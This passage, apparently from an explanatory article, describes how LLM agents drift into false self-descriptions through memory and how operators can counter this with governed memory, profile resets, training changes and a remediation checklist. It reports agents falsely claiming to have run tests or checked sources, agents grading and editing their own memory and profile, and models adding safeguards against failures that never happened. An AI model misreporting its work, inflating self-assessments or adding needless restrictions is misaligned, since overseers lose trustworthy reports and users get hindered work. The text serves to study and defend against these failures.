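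Finally, a change to an agent's profile should need evidence from outside the profile, such as logs, and a person's approval if the change matters. Another model's approval may not be enough. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) found that a stronger model, or one from a different family, does not automatically repair memories that an agent graded for itself, because its errors may resemble the agent's. The wording of the review matters too. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites evidence that models asked to improve an agent's software can add safeguards against failures that never happened, particularly when their instructions assume that something went wrong. It is therefore better to ask "Does the log support any change?" than "What have you learned about yourself?"

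### The SSGM proposal

Lam and colleagues combine several of these rules in their Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework, or SSGM. Software stands between the agent and its memory. When the agent proposes an update, Δ, the software compares it with a protected set of core facts and stores it only if the two do not contradict each other:

new memory = old memory + Δ, if Δ is consistent with the core facts

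new memory = old memory, otherwise

When the agent reads from memory, the software filters out entries that are stale, lack a trusted source or are ones the current user has no right to see. It also keeps a permanent log that the agent cannot edit, and periodically corrects the working memory against it. Lam and colleagues argue that this limits how far memory can drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total could reach 1,000ε after 1,000 updates. Correcting the memory every 20 updates would keep the total to about 20ε.

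This argument assumes that each correction brings the memory close to the truth. If the permanent log includes the assistant's replies, it also includes "I always check my sources", and correcting the memory against the log would restore that false claim. The log therefore needs to distinguish tool results from the assistant's statements. The core facts need the same care, because a protected entry that describes the assistant as careful would block evidence that it isn't.

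Lam and colleagues designed SSGM but did not build or test it. They suggest experiments for others, such as checking whether drift levels off in tasks of more than 100 turns. They expect its checks to slow the agent and sometimes reject real changes, such as a user's new address.

### Why restoring a profile may fail

Suppose an agent's profile changes from "careful" to "decisive", and an operator restores the old profile a month later. Notes such as "Fast answers work well for this team" and log entries of quick decisions remain. The agent can again conclude from them that it is decisive.

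Wang and colleagues express this with sets. If S is the collection of saved interpretations, M the record of past runs, and R the set of interpretations that the operator deletes, then:

S(after) = S(before) \ R

M(after) = M(before)

The backslash means "without". If R contains only the original profile, every later note remains. Deleting those notes as well still leaves the record of past runs. This may partly explain the lasting shift towards a decisive style in Tallam's first experiment.

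A fuller repair restores the profile and sets aside every interpretation the agent has written since the change. The log can stay, but each entry from that period should be labeled with the profile in use at the time. The agent can then attribute the quick decisions to an instruction when it writes new notes. This repair takes more work than restoring the profile alone, and it may hide useful notes about the user or the project until someone reviews them.

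General memory cleaning is a weaker alternative. AutoRefine, which scores and prunes saved lessons, did better than plain storage in only one of the six settings where Wang and colleagues compared them, and worse in four. The systems also differed in other ways, so pruning may not have caused the worse results.

### Training a model to treat its words as its own

If a false self-description also appears in fresh conversations without memory, the cause may lie in training. Ortega and colleagues propose a method that teaches a model to treat its own words as interventions. It uses a different error signal for each kind of text:

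- For text from outside, such as a user's message, the model predicts the next word and receives a penalty of −log P(actual word). Ortega and colleagues call this factual teaching.
- For its own text, the model samples a word, which goes into the history. An expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have written, and the penalty is −log P(expert's word). This is counterfactual teaching.

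The box game shows why counterfactual teaching could work. Suppose a player must choose a box twice before seeing inside either one. In recordings of the expert, the second choice always matches the first, so a model trained on them learns to repeat its own first choice with complete confidence. With counterfactual teaching, the model makes its first choice at random, and the expert then names the correct box. The model's choice is correct half the time, so it gets the lowest average penalty by giving each box a probability of 1/2, and it learns that its first choice is not evidence about the prize.

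A log could take the expert's place for a claim such as "I ran the tests". If the model made that claim falsely, training would reward it for continuing as someone who had read the log would. This is harder for "I am cautious", because there may be no agreed answer about whether it is true.

The method requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. A recording does not show what the expert would have done if the model had chosen differently. Switching to another recording does not help, because the hidden facts may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that more data would not solve. The model also has to learn to handle each word both as its own and as someone else's. With three words and two options for each, this distinction raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64. In a chat, the model could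 use the role labels to identify which case applies.

The method has had little testing on self-descriptions. The closest result is the padlock experiment by Douglas and colleagues. Huang and colleagues suggest training with rewards over whole conversations to reduce errors that carry over from earlier replies. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues that used such training to cut inconsistency in simulated personas by more than 55%. But a reward for consistency could strengthen lock-in if it favored agreement with whatever the model said first.

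Developers can also train the part of a system that writes memories. *KEEPER* (2026) trains a memory writer on correct reference memories and penalizes it when small changes to the old memory cause large changes in the new one. This may stop some errors from spreading, but the paper also describes how an already false claim can survive repeated rewriting.

A simpler precaution is to remove unsupported self-descriptions from training data and stop rewarding them. Restarting each round from the initial model also prevented most of the growth that Roe and colleagues observed in preference training. However, restarting also discards any useful habits the previous rounds added.

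### The trade-off with continuity

The crudest remedies remove the most false claims, since an empty memory contains no errors. *KEEPER* therefore measures how many errors persist together with how many valid facts survive. An operator should do the same, because the text that sustains a loop often sits beside text that the user needs:

| Type of text | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
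| Commitment | "I'll answer in French from now on." | Keep the exact words |
| Correction | "The first population figure was wrong." | Keep it with the correct figure |
| Record of an action | The output of a test | Keep it, or a link to it |
| Chosen detail | "Call me Robin." | Keep it while it is in use |
| Untested self-description | "I always check my sources." | Remove it, or replace it with the supporting facts |

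Losing a commitment can do more harm than the loop. An assistant that forgets its promise to answer in French is less reliable, and a companion chatbot that forgets its own name may upset its user. Losing a correction can bring back the original mistake. Erasing true records is worse still, because the agent then has less evidence against its next false description of itself.

How much history to remove depends on the system's task. A research assistant that answers separate questions can start most conversations afresh and lose little. A coding agent halfway through a long project would lose more, so its operator will usually have to remove individual claims and keep the logs.

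### What to do about a suspected loop

1. Save a copy of the conversation, the memory and the settings. Stop the agent from editing its own profile.
2. Look for evidence of the claim outside the model's own statements. If a log supports it, keep the claim and link it to the log.
3. Ask the same question in fresh conversations without memory. If the claim is just as common there, look at the system prompt and the training.
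4. Remove the claim from the conversation, but keep commitments, corrections and tool results. State the relevant facts in the system prompt without repeating the old wording.
5. Set aside every memory that came from the claim, including summaries and profile lines, and rebuild the profile from logs.
6. Replay the conversation with and without the claim to see whether the remedy worked, and check that the agent can still do its job. Consider retraining only if the problem keeps appearing in fresh conversations.
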